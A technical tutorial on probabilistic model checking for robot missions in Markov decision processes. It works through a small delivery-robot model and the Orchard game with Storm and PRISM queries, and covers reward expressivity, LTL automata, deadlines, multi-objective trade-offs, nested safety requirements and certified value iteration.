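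Policy iteration avoids the mistake by changing an action only when the new one is strictly better. Forejt and colleagues apply the same rule during value iteration. Their algorithm stores an action for each state and replaces it only in rounds where the state's value rises. In round 1, "go" raises the corridor's value from 0 to 0.8, so the algorithm stores "go". In round 3, "wait" ties with "go" at 0.935, but the corridor's value does not rise, so "go" stays. In round 4, "go" has the higher value again.

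Another method works backwards from the goal after the values are known. It assigns an action to a state only if the action attains the maximum and may lead to the goal or to a state that already has an action. The corridor gets "go", which may lead straight to the goal. "Wait" doesn't qualify because it leads only back to the corridor. The start then gets "detour", which leads to the corridor. Every state with a positive value receives an action that keeps a path to the goal open, so the resulting policy attains the computed probability.

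### The same steps in Storm

In PRISM's language, the whole five-state model takes a few lines:

```
mdp
module robot
  // 0 start, 1 corridor, 2 goal, 3 crash, 4 parked
  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [ramp]   s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=2) + 0.10:(s'=3);
  [detour] s=0 -> 1:(s'=1);
  [crawl]  s=0 -> 0.88:(s'=2) + 0.12:(s'=4);
  [go]     s=1 -> 0.80:(s'=2) + 0.15:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=3);
  [wait]   s=1 -> 1:true;
  [stay]   s>=2 -> 1:true;
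endmodule
label "goal"  = s=2;
label "crash" = s=3;
```

Through Storm's Python interface, a user can build the model, pose the query, extract the policy, apply it and check the induced Markov chain:

```
program = stormpy.parse_prism_program("robot.prism")
query = stormpy.parse_properties('Pmax=? [ !"crash" U "goal" ]')[0]
model = stormpy.build_model(program, [query])
result = stormpy.model_checking(model, query, extract_scheduler=True)
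chain = model.apply_scheduler(result.scheduler)
check = stormpy.model_checking(chain, query)
```

The last line takes little compute and guards against a faulty policy extraction. Both results should be about 0.9412 at the start. If the extraction had wrongly chosen "wait", the second result would be 0.

Volk and colleagues go through these steps with the full version of the children's game Orchard. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, and a raven starts five steps away. On each turn, the player rolls a die that shows a type of fruit, the raven or a basket. If it shows a fruit, the player picks one of that type, and if it shows the raven, the raven moves one step closer. A basket lets the player choose any fruit, which is the only real decision in the game. Storm can reduce the model's roughly 22,500 states by 95% by merging those that behave alike.

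The query `Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"]` returns 0.6314, so even perfect players lose more than a third of their games. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration 0.24 seconds, and their results differed by less than one part in ten million.

The extracted policy is a list with one action per state, which is hard for a person to read. When Volk and colleagues used a program to convert the list into a decision tree, the tree had 15 layers, partly because some of Storm's choices were arbitrary. They then used a synthesis tool to search for a policy that a small tree could express, and allowed the tree to test which type of fruit had the most pieces left. Within a minute, the tool found a simple rule, which is to pick the type with the most pieces left.

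Volk and colleagues also applied the winning policy to the model and used the induced chain to compute the probability that the player picks all the cherries before the raven arrives. It was 0.7726, whereas a policy optimized for that objective achieves 0.9121. An optimal policy is optimal only for the query that produced it, and further queries on the induced chain show how it performs in other respects. For the delivery robot, one such query is `P=? [ F "crash" ]`.

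### Rewards instead of formulas

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error, usually defines the task through a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and whose total it tries to maximize. For "not crash until goal", the agent receives 1 on entering a goal state and 0 at every other step, and both goal and crash states are final. The total reward of a path is 1 if the path satisfies the mission and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the satisfaction probability. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses this correspondence. The values $x_s$ of the Pmax query coincide with the value function of reinforcement learning, provided the agent does not discount later rewards.

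Discounting means multiplying a reward by a factor $\gamma < 1$ for every step before the agent receives it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the ramp is worth 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The detour takes at least two steps, so even if the robot uses the ramp whenever it returns to the start, the detour is worth 0.95² × (0.80 + 0.15 × 0.855), or about 0.838. Discounting therefore makes the ramp the best choice, which lowers the success probability from 0.941 to 0.90 and raises the crash probability from 0.059 to 0.10.

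The detour is best again once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.967. In a finite MDP, a discount factor close enough to 1 always favours a policy with the highest success probability, because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. The required factor depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer of a learning system may not know.

A discount of 0.95 has the same effect as a 5% chance, at every step, that the mission ends without a reward. If the parcel is urgent, this may reasonably describe what the owner wants, but the resulting number is no longer the probability of "not crash until goal". A mathematical benefit of discounting is that the equations have only one solution, because waiting now reduces the value by 5% per step and so no longer ties with "go".

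Rewards can also encode preferences that the formula omits. For example, a large enough penalty for crashing makes crawling the best policy, even though crawling delivers fewer parcels than the detour.

### What rewards can express

For some combinations of task and environment, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where a task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of paths of a fixed length. For finite environments, they also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

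A small example shows how a reward can fail where a formula succeeds. A robot has to pass two pillars, each on the left or on the right. Its owner doesn't mind which side it chooses, as long as it is the same side both times. With labels for the passages, the LTL formula is G ¬left ∨ G ¬right. Now let the rewards be $l_1$ and $r_1$ for passing the first pillar on the left and right, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ for the second. Both acceptable routes must earn the maximum $m$, so

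$$l_1 + l_2 = r_1 + r_2 = m.$$

The two unacceptable routes earn $l_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 + l_2$. These sums add up to $2m$, so at least one is $m$ or more. So no choice of rewards makes the acceptable routes better than both unacceptable ones.

The argument assumes that the state between the pillars does not record which side the robot took. If it did, the reward for the second pillar could depend on the side taken at the first. A model checker succeeds with the formula because it builds an automaton from it and uses the automaton to add this memory to the state. The advantage of the formula is that nobody has to work out by hand what the robot must remember.

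Some known limits of rewards also apply to formulas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses a case from Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. In the five-state model, "crawl, and go if in the corridor" and "crawl, and wait if in the corridor" are such a pair. Both satisfy the formula with probability 0.88 from the start, so the formula cannot rank them either.

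*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. A crash limit is a simple case with two objectives. If the owner wants as many deliveries as possible with a crash probability of at most 0.03, the best policy chooses at random between the detour and crawling. A single reward cannot make this mixture the only best policy, because a mixture earns the maximum only if each policy in it does too. Several rewards together can express much more, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

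### What an agent can learn without a model

A model checker takes the transition probabilities from the model, but a learning agent has to discover the effects of actions by trying them, which makes some formulas much harder to handle. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the usual approach to LTL objectives, which is to combine the environment with an automaton for the formula and then construct a reward on the combined model. According to Shao, existing methods that guarantee an optimal policy this way are impractical because they need a great many trials and it is unclear how to set the parameters on which the guarantee depends. The thesis presents a provably optimal algorithm that needs fewer trials than earlier methods.

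A more basic obstacle is that some objectives may not be feasible to learn, and *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines which ones are. Suppose a robot has two buttons and doesn't know which is which. Each press of one button takes it to the goal with probability $p$, each press of the other makes it crash with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. Always pressing the right button satisfies "not crash until goal" with probability 1, and always pressing the wrong one satisfies it with probability 0. If $p$ is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that nothing has happened after 10,000 presses, in which case the robot has learned nothing about which button to choose. Any number of trials fixed in advance is too few if $p$ is small enough.

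A model checker does not have this difficulty, because $p$ and the effect of each button are part of its input. A deadline also removes the difficulty for the learner. If the robot must arrive within 100 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the right button succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most that amount.

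## Missions with an order, a deadline or competing requirements

For a single until formula, the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness. Many robots have missions with more parts, such as visiting rooms in a certain order, arriving by a certain time, or making as many deliveries as possible while keeping the crash risk below a limit. Model checkers can handle all three, but they need more computation and the policies are more complicated.

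### Visiting A, then B, and never C

Suppose a hospital robot must collect a parcel in storeroom A, take it to ward B and never enter stairwell C. If the labels $a$, $b$ and $c$ mark these places, the mission in LTL is

$$\mathsf{F}(a \wedge \mathsf{F}\,b) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg c.$$

The left part, F($a$ ∧ F $b$), means that the robot is in A at some point, and in B at that point or later. The simpler formula (F $a$) ∧ (F $b$) would accept the two visits in either order, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues note. F($a$ ∧ F $b$) alone still allows a useless early visit to B, as long as the robot returns to B after A. Adding ¬$b$ U $a$ rules this out.

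Formulas for longer sequences are easy to get wrong. Tumova and colleagues give the formula $(\neg\varphi_3 \,\mathsf{U}\, \varphi_2) \wedge (\neg\varphi_2 \,\mathsf{U}\, \varphi_1)$ for "first $\varphi_1$, then $\varphi_2$, then $\varphi_3$". It requires $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ to happen, but it can be true even if $\varphi_3$ never happens. If a robot must make all three stops, the formula also needs the condition $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi_3$.

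For a single until, the model checker makes the goal and crash states final. This doesn't work here, because entering B completes the mission only if the robot has already been in A. The model checker therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of each state the robot enters and keeps track of progress. Four automaton states are enough for this mission:

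| Automaton state | Progress so far | Next, on reading only $a$ | Next, on reading only $b$ | Next, on reading no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not yet in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | in A, but not in B since | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | in A, then in B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| fail | in C at some point | fail | fail | fail |

Reading $c$ leads to "fail" from every state. A path satisfies the formula exactly if the automaton reaches state 2 and stays there forever.

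The next step is to build the product, a larger MDP whose states are pairs of a model state $s$ and an automaton state $q$. If $\tau(q, L(s'))$ is the automaton's next state on reading the labels of $s'$, the product has the transition probabilities

$$\delta'\big((s,q),\alpha\big)\big((s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}\delta(s,\alpha)(s') & \text{if } q'=\tau(q,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

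The robot's actions thus keep their original probabilities, and the automaton only records what happens.

Suppose a hall connects A, B and the stairwell. Each trip from the hall to A or B has a 5% chance of ending in the stairwell, where the robot remains. The way back to the hall is safe, and the robot can also stay in B. This model has four states, so the product has 16 pairs, eight of which the robot can reach. In the pair (B, 2), the robot can stay in B forever with the mission fulfilled. The robot must therefore maximize its probability of reaching (B, 2), which is 0.95² = 0.9025 by the methods for simple reachability.

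The best policy in the product is to go to A from (hall, 0) and to B from (hall, 1). In the original model, both pairs correspond to the same state, the hall, so the robot has to remember whether it has been in A. Without this memory, a deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the hall and succeeds with probability 0. A memoryless policy that chooses at random in the hall succeeds with probability at most about 0.60. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a deterministic policy with finite memory can always attain the maximum probability of satisfying an LTL formula.

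### What the automaton costs

Some missions never end, as when a guard robot has to keep visiting both the kitchen and its charger, which is written in LTL as GF *kitchen* ∧ GF *charger*. The automaton for such a mission needs a rule for accepting infinite runs. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs $(F, E)$ of sets of states, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $F$ infinitely often and $E$ only finitely often.

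The model checker then finds the end components of the product in which the robot can satisfy this rule. For the guard robot, these are the components that contain both a kitchen state and a charger state, because a robot inside one can keep visiting both with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the mission is the highest probability of reaching such a component.

For an MDP, the automaton generally has to be deterministic, which makes it larger. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a run if any sequence of choices among them satisfies its acceptance condition. For "eventually always within wifi range", for example, one choice can mark the moment after which the robot never loses the signal. When later events are random, nobody can know at that moment whether the choice is right. According to Tumova and colleagues, the size of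 a nondeterministic automaton is exponential in the length of the formula, though usually much smaller in practice, while that of a deterministic Rabin automaton is doubly exponential.

The total time to check an LTL formula is therefore doubly exponential in the formula's length but polynomial in the size of the MDP. A formula with a single temporal operator over labels, such as "not crash until goal", needs no automaton and can be checked in time linear in its length. Co-safe formulas, which become true within finite time and then stay true, need only an ordinary finite automaton that stops once the mission is complete.

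The wording of a mission can affect the computation needed to check it more than the number of places does. To check visits to ten rooms in a fixed order, the automaton needs 11 states, one for each number of completed visits from zero to ten. Allowing any order makes the mission less restrictive but harder to check, because the automaton must record which rooms the robot has visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. With a building model of 10,000 states, the product has up to 110,000 pairs for the fixed order and about 10 million for the free one.

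### Deadlines

Bounded until, written $a \,\mathsf{U}^{\le k}\, b$, requires $b$ to occur within $k$ steps and $a$ to hold until then. In PRISM and Storm, the query for a three-step limit is `Pmax=? [ !"crash" U<=3 "goal" ]`.

Value iteration solves this directly, because its $n$-th round gives the highest probability of success within $n$ steps. The program runs exactly $k$ rounds, so it doesn't have to decide when the values are close enough to their limit. In the five-state model, the results are:

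| Step limit | Best action at the start | Success probability | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ramp | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | ramp | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | detour | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| 5 | detour | 0.940 | 0.060 |
| none | detour | 0.941 | 0.059 |

With one or two steps, the ramp is best, because the detour needs at least two steps and leaves no time for a second attempt. With three steps, the detour is the best first choice, but the ramp is best if the robot is sent back to the start, so the policy must track how many steps remain. It may have to store a separate action for every combination of state and remaining steps.

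The table also shows that a tight deadline makes the robot crash more often. Once the robot misses the deadline, the formula is false whatever it does next. From then on, a policy that only maximises the bounded-until probability need not avoid crashes, so the designer must add a separate requirement if a late robot should still drive carefully.

A step is one transition of the model, however long it takes. If the ramp takes ten seconds and the detour five minutes, the limit should apply to accumulated time rather than the number of steps. Storm can do this by treating time as a reward and bounding its total. The online tutorial Storm's *Step Two* limits the number of rounds in the children's game Orchard in the same way. Players need at least 16 rounds to pick all 16 pieces of fruit. The highest probability of winning is 0.004 within 16 rounds, 0.21 within 20, 0.55 within 25 and 0.62 within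 30, against 0.631 without a limit. Here too the best policy depends on the history, and Storm represents it as a finite-state machine, according to Volk and colleagues.

### Success against crashes

The Pmax query for the five-state model selects the detour, which crashes on 5.9% of trips. An owner who finds this too dangerous can cap the crash probability and ask for the best success probability under the cap:

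```
multi(Pmax=? [ !"crash" U "goal" ], P<=0.03 [ F "crash" ])
```

This is a multi-objective query. Storm's query guide describes three forms. If every requirement has a threshold, Storm checks whether a single policy can meet them all. If one requirement has no threshold, as here, Storm returns the best value for it. If several have no threshold, it returns the Pareto curve. PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* defines this curve as the set of value pairs in which neither value can improve without making the other worse.

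Four policies show what the curve looks like for the delivery robot:

| Policy | Crash probability | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| crawl | 0 | 0.88 |
| detour once, then crawl if sent back | 0.05 | 0.932 |
| always detour | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| ramp | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The ramp is not on the curve, because the detour delivers more parcels with fewer crashes. The other three policies lie on a straight line from (0, 0.88) to (0.059, 0.941), and this line is the whole curve. Every point on it is achievable, because the robot can choose at random between crawling and always taking the detour. If it picks the detour with probability $\lambda$ and keeps to that choice for the whole trip, both probabilities are weighted averages:

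$$\text{crash} = 0.0588\,\lambda, \qquad \text{success} = 0.88 + 0.0612\,\lambda.$$

Capping the crash probability at 0.03 gives $\lambda = 0.51$ and a success probability of 0.911. The robot could instead make a new random choice each time it returns to the start, which would require no memory. Choosing the detour about 55% of the time would then give the same crash and success probabilities.

The slope of the line is 0.0612/0.0588 = 1.04, so the agent gains 1.04 deliveries for each additional crash. The slope is also the crash penalty at which a reward maximiser changes policy. If a delivery has reward 1 and a crash has penalty $c$, the expected reward is 0.88 for crawling and $0.941 - 0.0588c$ for the detour, and the two are equal at $c = 1.04$. This agrees with the earlier break-even ratio of 2.04, which also counts the reward of 1 for the lost delivery. A designer who doesn't know what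 penalty to set can use the curve to decide whether 1.04 more deliveries justify one more crash.

Model checkers use the same connection to find the curve. Dave (2020) explains in *Multi-Objective Adversary Generation Mismatch*, a thread on PRISM's user forum, that PRISM tries different weighted sums of the objectives, each of which gives a corner of the curve. In the five-state model, a crash penalty below 1.04 leads to the detour, and a higher penalty leads to crawling. Mixing these two policies gives the points in between. The thread also contains a fix for a fault in the policies that PRISM generated for such queries, so it is worth checking a generated policy by applying it to the model and recomputing both probabilities.

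The requirements can also be full LTL formulas. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) describe how to handle these in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. The program builds a product of the MDP with one automaton per requirement. For each end component that is not part of a larger one, it determines which sets of requirements the agent can satisfy together by staying inside. It then merges the component into one state with an exit for each such set, which leaves a reachability problem with several targets. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of requirements, because the automata multiply the size of the product and $k$ requirements have $2^k$ subsets. Three automata with four states each can make the product 64 times as large as the MDP.

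In Orchard, the objectives could be a long game and a good chance of winning. In Storm's tutorial, the maximum expected game length falls only slightly, from 22.34 to 21.79 rounds, when policies must win at least 60% of the time. The policies that prolong the game the most must therefore win less than 60% of the time.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues reproduce a curve of the trade-offs between three objectives for a mobile robot: avoiding collisions, reaching the target and saving energy. The policies on the curve differ in how the robot determines its position along the way. Such a curve shows how much more energy the robot must use to lower its collision risk, but it covers only the harms that the modeller included.

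### Is a randomised safety policy acceptable?

Under the best policy that meets the crash cap of 0.03, the robot chooses at random whether to take a risk. The argument for this policy is that over 1,000 trips it delivers 911 parcels on average, with 30 crashes, whereas crawling delivers 880. Every trip also meets the owner's limit, because its crash probability is 0.03 before the robot makes its choice.

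Once the robot has made its random choice, however, the crash probability is zero on 49% of trips and 0.059, nearly twice the cap of 0.03, on the other 51%. Someone who meets the robot on a detour could fairly object that the owner has not kept the risk below the cap. The random choice also makes accidents harder to investigate unless the robot logs each choice, because replaying the same situation may produce a different action.

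Any deterministic policy that starts with the detour and ever tries "go" has a crash probability of at least 0.05, and the ramp has 0.10. Under a cap of 0.03, the best deterministic policy is therefore to crawl, which makes 31 fewer deliveries per 1,000 trips than the best randomized policy. If the cap were 0.05, the deterministic policy "detour once, then crawl if sent back" would achieve the best possible value of 0.932, so randomness would not help.

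The objection is to averaging risk across trips, so it applies even without a random choice. The owner could instead use a timetable that assigns the detour to 51 of every 100 trips. The robot would be predictable and the average crash risk would be the same, but the riskier trips would still exceed 0.03. If the cap applies to the fleet as a whole, both the timetable and the random choice satisfy it. If it applies to each person who meets the robot, neither does, and the robot has to crawl. The query limits only the average over all runs of the model, so people have to decide which kind of cap they mean before they rely on it.

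### Requirements about future risk

A limit on the total crash probability says nothing about how dangerous the robot's situation may become along the way. In PCTL, one can write such a requirement by placing one probability bound inside another:

$$P_{\ge 0.9}\big[\,\mathsf{G}\; P_{\ge 0.6}(\neg\textit{crash} \;\mathsf{W}\; \textit{goal})\,\big].$$

This means that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot never enters a state from which its chance of satisfying the weak until formula is below 0.6.

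Ordinary model checking first labels the states where the inner bound holds, then treats the outer formula like any other. Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* that each bound may then refer to a different policy, but a robot can follow only one policy at a time. In the five-state model, one policy succeeds with probability 0.94 and another never crashes, but no policy does both. In synthesis, whether the inner bound holds in a state depends on what the policy will do later, so the program can't fix the labels in advance.

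An example from the same paper shows that the safest policy overall can violate a nested requirement. The requirement is that, with probability at least 7/12, the agent only enters states from which its chance of staying safe is at least 7/12. One route stays safe with probability 3/4, but it violates the requirement because half of its runs pass through a state where the chance of staying safe is only 1/2. Another route stays safe with probability 2/3, and the remaining third of its runs go directly to an unsafe state. This route meets the requirement because it avoids all states below the inner bound with probability 2/3, even though more of its runs end badly. A nested bound makes sense if people want to avoid precarious situations themselves, for instance because they could not intervene in time, but it does not replace a limit on total harm.

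How hard synthesis is depends on which formulas one allows. Ohlmann and colleagues survey the known results for policies that may use memory and randomness:

| Type of requirement | Status of synthesis |
|---|---|
| several separate limits on reaching bad states | solvable in polynomial time |
| co-safe PCTL | solvable, but in triply exponential time |
| safe PCTL (weak until and "next", no ordinary until) | unknown |
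| PCTL without step limits | unknown |
| PCTL with step limits | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers correctly for every model and formula. The paper's introduction applies the word to PCTL in general, but the results it lists prove this only for richer versions of the logic. If the policy must be deterministic and memoryless, a program could in principle try every policy. The problem is then NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

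The paper contributes an algorithm for Continuing PCTL, a fragment of safe PCTL. Its formulas may nest probability bounds but may not contain "or", "next" or ordinary until. The algorithm extends value iteration by storing a set of promises for each state instead of one number. Each promise is a combination of bounds that a single policy can guarantee from that state. In every round, the algorithm combines the promises of the successor states into new ones. The resulting policy stores the promise it must currently satisfy and updates it after each step.

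Ohlmann and colleagues prove that every promise the algorithm stores is achievable, and that the algorithm finds a suitable policy after finitely many rounds if some policy would still meet the requirement with every threshold raised slightly. The published procedure stops only when it finds a policy, so it runs forever if none exists.

The experiments test the algorithm on two small grid worlds with slippery floors and unsafe edges. In the 7 × 7 grid, the best policy for the nested requirement takes the right corridor, which has a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge than the left corridor but a lower probability of entering a high-risk state. The trade-off curves consist of steps rather than straight lines because choosing at random between two policies also averages their inner probabilities, and the average may fall below the required 0.6 even if one of the policies meets it.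 The experiments show that the method runs on small examples, and the paper has no speed comparison because no earlier algorithm handles these formulas.

Continuing PCTL lacks the ordinary until operator, so the algorithm can guarantee that a delivery robot stays within its limits on present and future risk, but not that the parcel ever arrives.

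## How far the computed probability can be trusted

For the five-state model, a model checker computes a probability of 0.941 that the best policy delivers the parcel. This number could mislead the robot's owner if the program miscalculated, if the modeller left out details to keep the model small enough to analyse, or if the transition probabilities differ from those in the building. Researchers have largely solved miscalculation, but doubts about the model are much harder to settle.

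### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the true probabilities from below and usually stops once no value changes by more than a threshold, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in most model checkers. This works well in the five-state model because the remaining error is about 18% of the last change. In other models, the values may be rising so slowly that the iteration stops while they are still far from the true probabilities.

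Suppose a robot is waiting at a busy crossing. At each step it reaches the goal with probability 0.0000003, crashes with probability 0.0000001 and otherwise stays where it is. Reaching the goal is three times as likely as crashing, so the true success probability is 0.75. Value iteration raises the value from 0 to 0.0000003 in its first round, and because this change is below the threshold, the program stops and reports a success probability of almost zero. Some tools measure the change relative to the current value instead. They would continue for about 840,000 rounds but still stop at about 0.21.

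Real tools have made this mistake on less extreme models. *Sound Value Iteration* describes a small MDP whose correct answer is 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the threshold. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, which is closer but also comes with no guarantee. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, note that the error stays within the threshold on most case studies, but that the problem has also occurred in benchmarks and real-life studies.

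When Volk and colleagues loosened the threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 for the game Orchard, Storm returned a winning probability of 0.5815 instead of 0.6314. The error is smaller than 0.1 in this case, and the result is too low, as it always is when value iteration from 0 stops early. A low estimate is cautious for a probability of success, but it makes the robot look safer than it is when the query asks for the highest probability of a crash.

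### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration adds a second value iteration that starts from 1 in the undecided states and approaches the true probabilities from above. For the start state of the five-state model, the two sequences are:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.935 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.935 | 0.9425 |
| 5 | 0.94025 | 0.9425 |

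After five rounds, the midpoint is 0.9414, which is within 0.0012 of the true value. The program can continue until this margin is as small as the user wants.

The upper bounds fall only because the program first merges the end components. Merging removes "wait" from the model but takes extra memory. Interval iteration can also be slow. PRISM and Storm needed about 300,000 rounds for the MDP on which they had earlier returned 0.7248, and the busy crossing would take about 33 million.

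Sound value iteration makes better use of each round. For every state $s$, it computes the probability $x_k(s)$ of reaching the goal within $k$ steps and the probability $y_k(s)$ that the outcome is still open after $k$ steps. If there are no choices to make, the success probability lies between

$$x_k(s) + y_k(s)\cdot \min_{t}\frac{x_k(t)}{1-y_k(t)} \quad\text{and}\quad x_k(s) + y_k(s)\cdot \max_{t}\frac{x_k(t)}{1-y_k(t)},$$

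where $t$ ranges over the undecided states. The fraction is the share of successes among the runs from $t$ that end within $k$ steps. At the busy crossing, it is 0.0000003/0.0000004 = 0.75 after a single step. Both bounds are then 0.75, and the program is finished after one round.

When the model includes choices between actions, the calculation is harder because the actions that look best over $k$ steps may not be best in the long run. The algorithm therefore also records the upper bounds for which its chosen actions remain optimal. In its developers' tests on 130 combinations of model and query, it was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

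Optimistic value iteration first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and applies the Bellman equations to it once. If this raises none of the guessed values, they are all at least as high as the true probabilities, because value iteration from 0 starts below the guesses and can never rise above them.

For the five-state model, a guess of 0.95 for both the start and the corridor passes the test. "Go" gives 0.9425 in the corridor, while "detour" and "wait" give 0.95, so neither value rises. A guess of 0.94 fails because "go" would raise the corridor's value to 0.941. The test works even with "wait" in the model, so the program doesn't need to merge end components.

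In an example from Hartmanns and Kaminski, the correct answer is 0.5, but ordinary value iteration with a threshold of 0.05 stops at 0.42. Optimistic value iteration then tries 0.47 as an upper bound, but the next round raises this value to 0.476, so the attempt fails. The program resumes with a smaller threshold, reaches 0.474 and tries 0.524. This time the next round lowers the value to 0.519, which proves that 0.524 is an upper bound. Difficult cases may need many attempts, but the guarantee often adds little running time. In Orchard, optimistic value iteration took 0.018 seconds and ordinary value iteration took 0.015.

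*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method based on guessing the values of selected states avoids the exponential worst case of these variants on Markov chains. It also compares a version for MDPs with the earlier variants on 474 benchmark examples. The choice of method hardly affected the runtime in nearly two thirds of them. Every method took less than a tenth of a second in 170 examples, and the runtimes were within 10% of each other in another 135. Of the remaining examples, the new method was fastest in 86 and an older one in 83.

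### Bugs, rounding and certificates

A method that is correct in theory can still produce wrong answers if its description or implementation contains a mistake. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits a detail, which causes a problem on only one of the 78 models in the widely used Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. It also reports that interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs in the model checker mcsta.

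Rounding is another source of error. Computers normally store numbers with about 16 significant digits and round after each operation, so a probability just below a required 0.99 can appear to meet the requirement. Programs can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Storm can also calculate with exact fractions, but this takes much longer and is only practical for smaller models.

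The program can output a certificate, a short proof of its result that a separate and much simpler program can check, so the user does not have to trust the whole program that computed it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops such certificates for all finite MDPs. To certify an upper bound, the program supplies one value per state, and the checker applies the test from optimistic value iteration.

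To certify a lower bound on the highest success probability, the program supplies a value and a distance for each state. The goal has value 1 and distance 0. For every other state with a positive value, the checker verifies that:

- some action offers at least the claimed value;
- an action that does so may lead to a state with a smaller distance.

In the five-state model, the program could report the value 0.941 for both the start and the corridor, with distances 2 and 1. In the corridor, "go" gives 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.941 = 0.94115 and may lead to the goal. At the start, "detour" gives 0.941 and leads to the corridor, so the checker accepts both values. It would reject a value of 1 for both states because the only action that gives 1 in the corridor is "wait", which leads straight back to the corridor and so does not reduce the distance.

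Chatterjee and colleagues proved the soundness of these certificates in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and generated a verified certificate checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce certificates and used them to certify reference results for the benchmark set. A certificate applies only to the table of states and transitions that the certificate checker receives, so checking it would not detect an error the model checker made in building that table from the user's description.

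The alternative is to verify the model checker itself. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) verified several algorithms that maximise discounted rewards, and corrected a mistake in a textbook proof. Their programs could handle millions of transitions, but they used exact arithmetic and were too slow to compete with ordinary tools.

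Kohlen and colleagues removed this drawback for interval iteration. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that their program's lower and upper bounds enclose the true probability even with rounding errors, and built the program into mcsta. They tested it on 49 benchmark instances with one million to 100 million states. It was about as fast as two unverified versions and used on average 20% more memory than one of them. The proof does not guarantee that the rounded bounds come close together, but they did in all 49 instances.

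Other parts of mcsta remain unverified, including the code that reads the model, the step that merges end components and the conversion of probabilities into rounded numbers. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2026) continues the work on verified model checking with machine-checked proofs for a method that can also explain why a requirement fails, but it does not yet provide an efficient program for the method.

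### What the tool comparisons show

QComp, a competition for probabilistic model checkers, first took place in 2019. According to Hensel and colleagues, who develop Storm, their tool solved more benchmark instances that year than the other general-purpose tools and was generally faster. They also caution that no single method is best for all models. The competing tools have changed since 2019.

Someone choosing settings today may find comparisons of algorithms more useful. The University of Twente's *TACAS paper accepted (Arnd Hartmanns)* summarises a 2023 practitioner's guide that compared variants of value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. For the 2026 revision, Hartmanns and colleagues tested rounded and exact versions of all the algorithms with two model checkers on three benchmark sets. Both guides recommend ordinary or optimistic value iteration as a default and other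 algorithms for specific settings. For a safety decision, optimistic value iteration is the better default because its error margin is proven.

### Models that are too large

The number of states grows multiplicatively with each detail the modeller adds, a problem called state explosion. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 positions. With eight headings and 100 battery levels, the model has 8 million states, which is within the range that Kohlen and colleagues tested. Adding a second identical robot raises the total to 64 trillion states, and storing one number for each would take about 500 terabytes.

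Decision diagrams save memory by storing repeated patterns only once. If a robot moves the same way at all 100 battery levels, for example, the diagram can describe the movement once. In Orchard, Storm stores 44,954 transitions in a diagram with 946 nodes, and the set of 22,469 states in one with 88 nodes. Diagrams work best for models with a regular structure. They may help less with the computed probabilities, which can differ from state to state even if the transitions follow a simple pattern.

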